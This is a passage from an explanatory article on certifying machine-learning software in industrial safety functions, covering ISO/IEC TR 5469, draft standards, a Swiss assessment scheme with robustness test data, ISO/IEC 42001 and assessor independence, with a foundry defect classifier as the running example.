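The technology class describes how well engineers can assess the AI. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover what the standards do not. In Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. A single component can span several classes. The conventional program code that runs a neural network may belong to Class I, while the network itself more likely belongs to Class II or III.

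At level D, the ordinary rules of risk reduction are sufficient whatever the class, and the software may even keep learning while it runs. The foundry can cheaply keep its classifier at level D by giving the gate's guard its own hardware. If both ran on one computer, a classifier crash could disable the guard, and the classifier would no longer belong at level D.

A person detector that stops the robot is at level A1. The report has no suitable methods for it if the network is in Class III. At levels A1 to C, the report covers only software that stops learning before it goes into service. This is stricter than the Machinery Regulation, which allows a safety component to keep learning if a notified body has assessed it. A plant can move the detector to level C by using a light curtain to protect people and the camera only to slow the robot early, so that the curtain rarely has to stop it.

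Level C is stricter than it looks, because there is no known solution for a Class III model at that level either. Read literally, this would also rule out a learned controller for a distillation column if nobody could limit how often it triggers the interlocks. The fallback needs such a limit anyway, and the limit would be one way to argue for Class II.

The weak point of the scheme is the line between Class II and Class III, which depends on whether the additional methods are good enough. The developer and the assessor are likely to disagree about that. TR 5469 presents its table as an example and, as a technical report, contains no requirements, so it does not support a supplier's claim to be "certified to TR 5469".

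### Standards in preparation

According to BSI, the British standards body, the gap in the existing standards is the reason for a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. They will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Assessors would use them together with the existing standards. The examples of application are in a separate document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The comment period on its committee draft, an early version in which much can still change, closed on 11 April 2026.

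The third edition of IEC 61508, which will replace the 2010 edition, is further along. Voting on its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the new edition's expected date in *Standards Development*.

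The new edition will contain little guidance on assessing learned software. A draft that BSI released for comment refers to software technology classes I, II and III, the same labels as in TR 5469. But according to the IEC's summary of Part 1, the requirements connected with its clarifications on AI, human factors and security apply only to the hazard and risk analysis, and the standard refers to guidance elsewhere for the rest. A manufacturer of a person detector will therefore probably still need TS 22440 or a convincing argument of its own.

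The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing separate standards for the AI Act. The standards are late, and machine builders also have to wait for the Commission's delegated act.

### A Swiss scheme for trustworthy AI

Certification companies have begun to offer assessments without waiting for these standards. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which Forster, Schilling and colleagues presented at the SAIA 2024 symposium, describes a scheme developed in Switzerland by the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX. The scheme has 139 objectives, based on 38 standards, laws and guidelines. It also lists 260 "means of compliance" that an applicant can use to show that it has met the objectives, including procedures, documents and technical tests.

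The scheme has 105 means of compliance for reliability and 65 for human oversight, but only six for safety. Its developers had not yet added data governance, fairness or privacy. For a factory, the scheme is therefore closer to a thorough review of software quality than to an assessment of a safety function.

One objective requires the applicant to choose suitable performance measures, justify that choice, and state the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data. Letting applicants set their own targets is sensible, since no single limit could suit both a foundry and a hospital. But a certificate is then informative only if it comes with those targets. The foundry would have to look up whether the supplier promised to miss at most 10% of defects or at most 40%.

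For the technical tests, the team reviewed 95 methods and more than 55 measures of reliability, and selected 50 methods and 35 measures to try. It applied the scheme to software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites. Neither is a production system, although detecting vehicles near workers resembles detecting people. The university (ZHAW) reports that it tested the vehicle detector with different weather and distorted images, but gives no error rates.

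In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues (2024) reported quantitative results on skin lesion images. They trained a small neural network on a public collection of 25,331 images, without trying to maximize the network's performance. They disturbed each test image 1,000 times with camera noise, changes in brightness, or both.

| Disturbance | Average accuracy | Calibration error |
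|---|---|---|
| Moderate noise | 71.3% | 0.10 |
| Strong noise | 69.7% | 0.16 |
| Slightly brighter | 72.6% | 0.09 |
| Much brighter | 71.1% | 0.14 |
| Moderate noise and slightly brighter | 69.1% | 0.18 |
| Strong noise and much brighter | 67.5% | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the software's confidence and its accuracy. It more than doubled from the mildest disturbance to the strongest, while accuracy fell by only about five percentage points. A test of accuracy alone would have missed most of this problem, which matters because a deferral rule relies on the confidence scores.

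The results don't show whether the network should pass, because Denzel and colleagues set no target. Some figures are also hard to interpret. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy under the strongest disturbance is 67.5% plus or minus 35 percentage points, which puts its upper end above 100%, an impossible accuracy. The two published brightness levels also don't cover the whole stated operating domain, which includes both brighter and darker images.

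At the casting line, a low calibration error would be weak evidence too. A classifier that gave every casting a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% of castings are defective, but it could not distinguish good castings from defective ones. The foundry needs to know how accurate the scores are near its threshold of 0.0047, and the calibration error hardly reflects that because it is an average over all castings.

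The tests of transparency rely on a person's impression. One method maps the parts of the image that most influenced the model's output. Denzel and colleagues found that the map for one melanoma seemed to match the signs doctors look for. Forster and colleagues acknowledge a lack of established methods and measures for human oversight and fairness, and they expect further difficulties with language models.

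### Which part of a product is certified

A product containing machine learning can carry a valid safety certificate even if nobody has assessed the learned part. In the humanoid robot cell at Siemens, for example, established methods cover the light curtain and the safety PLC but not the balancing software. The robot's program for receiving the stop command follows an industrial programming standard, but Ding and colleagues stress that this does not make it a certified safety device. A brochure listing only the certificates of the purchased parts would be accurate but very misleading about the safety of the whole cell.

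The same division can be good engineering, because a plant whose light curtain protects people doesn't need a safety certificate for its camera software. The buyer only has to know which of the two is doing the protecting. A supplier should be able to answer these questions from the certificate and the assessor's report:

- Which function did the assessor examine, and to what grade?
- Does that function depend on the output of the learned software?
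- Which version of the software does the certificate name?
- For which lighting, speeds, clothing and products does it hold?
- Did the assessor run tests, or only read the supplier's results?
- Which changes require a new assessment?

The answer to the second question is usually the most informative. If it is no, the certificate may still be useful, but it is not evidence about the learned software's decisions.

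### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify decisions

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to develop or use AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, set objectives, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor interviews staff and follows a sample of cases through the records. The standard sets no maximum error rate because it has to apply to different kinds of organisations, such as banks and foundries.

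Two foundries could therefore both hold the certificate even though their classifiers perform very differently. One might set a limit of 10% missed defects and have a classifier that misses 5%. The other might set a limit of 40%, record why its managers find this acceptable, and miss 35%. A third foundry with a better classifier than either could fail the audit because it kept no records.

The certificate still gives some support to the fifth sub-claim in the foundry's case, that the evidence stays valid. An organisation that records software versions and investigates complaints is more likely to notice when its classifier gets worse. The auditor has checked that such procedures exist and that people follow them in the sampled cases, but not that the procedures would catch a new kind of crack in time.

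### How much the objections count

Critics object that a certificate describes a system on the day of the assessment, while learned software and its surroundings keep changing. Management certificates normally last three years, with an audit every year. A developer that retrains its software every month would release 36 versions over those three years. If a worn mould produced a new kind of crack, the foundry would usually learn of it from customers' complaints long before the next audit.

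IML4E, a European research project on industrial machine learning, proposed continuous certification as a remedy, in which audits continue while the system runs. Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, likewise want methods that keep an assurance case up to date as the system evolves, but they present this as a research agenda. The Swiss scheme already provides part of continuous certification, since its software automatically repeats the tests whenever a developer changes the model's code or data. Those tests would detect a bad update but not the worn mould, which changes neither the code nor the stored data, so continuous certification also needs freshly inspected castings from the line.

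A conflict of interest is harder to remove. The company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the assessor, and a strict assessor may lose the next contract. Bucaioni and colleagues describe "independent eyes", meaning checks by experts who took no part in the design, as an established principle of certification. The third edition of IEC 61508 will specify how independent the people who check safety work must be. Such rules separate assessors from the design team, but the company seeking the certificate still pays them. Accreditation helps somewhat, because another body then inspects the assessor's work. So does letting the company's customer bring its own castings for the test.

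New schemes have a similar problem. CertX helped develop the Swiss scheme and, ZHAW reports, now bases its services on it. This overlap is understandable in a field with few specialists, but it makes testing by outsiders more important. A simple test would be to give two assessors the same system and compare their verdicts.

The lack of test methods matters most for strict safety functions such as person detection, where an assessor's approval cannot replace the missing evidence. It matters little for the casting classifier, because the foundry only needs to show a miss rate below 10%, which it can do with 103 defective castings.

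The foundry could therefore ask an outside laboratory for a much narrower certificate than one for "trustworthy AI". The laboratory would certify that a particular version of the classifier missed no more than five of 103 defective castings that the customer had selected at random and the developer had never seen. The certificate would also record the date, the camera and the lighting.
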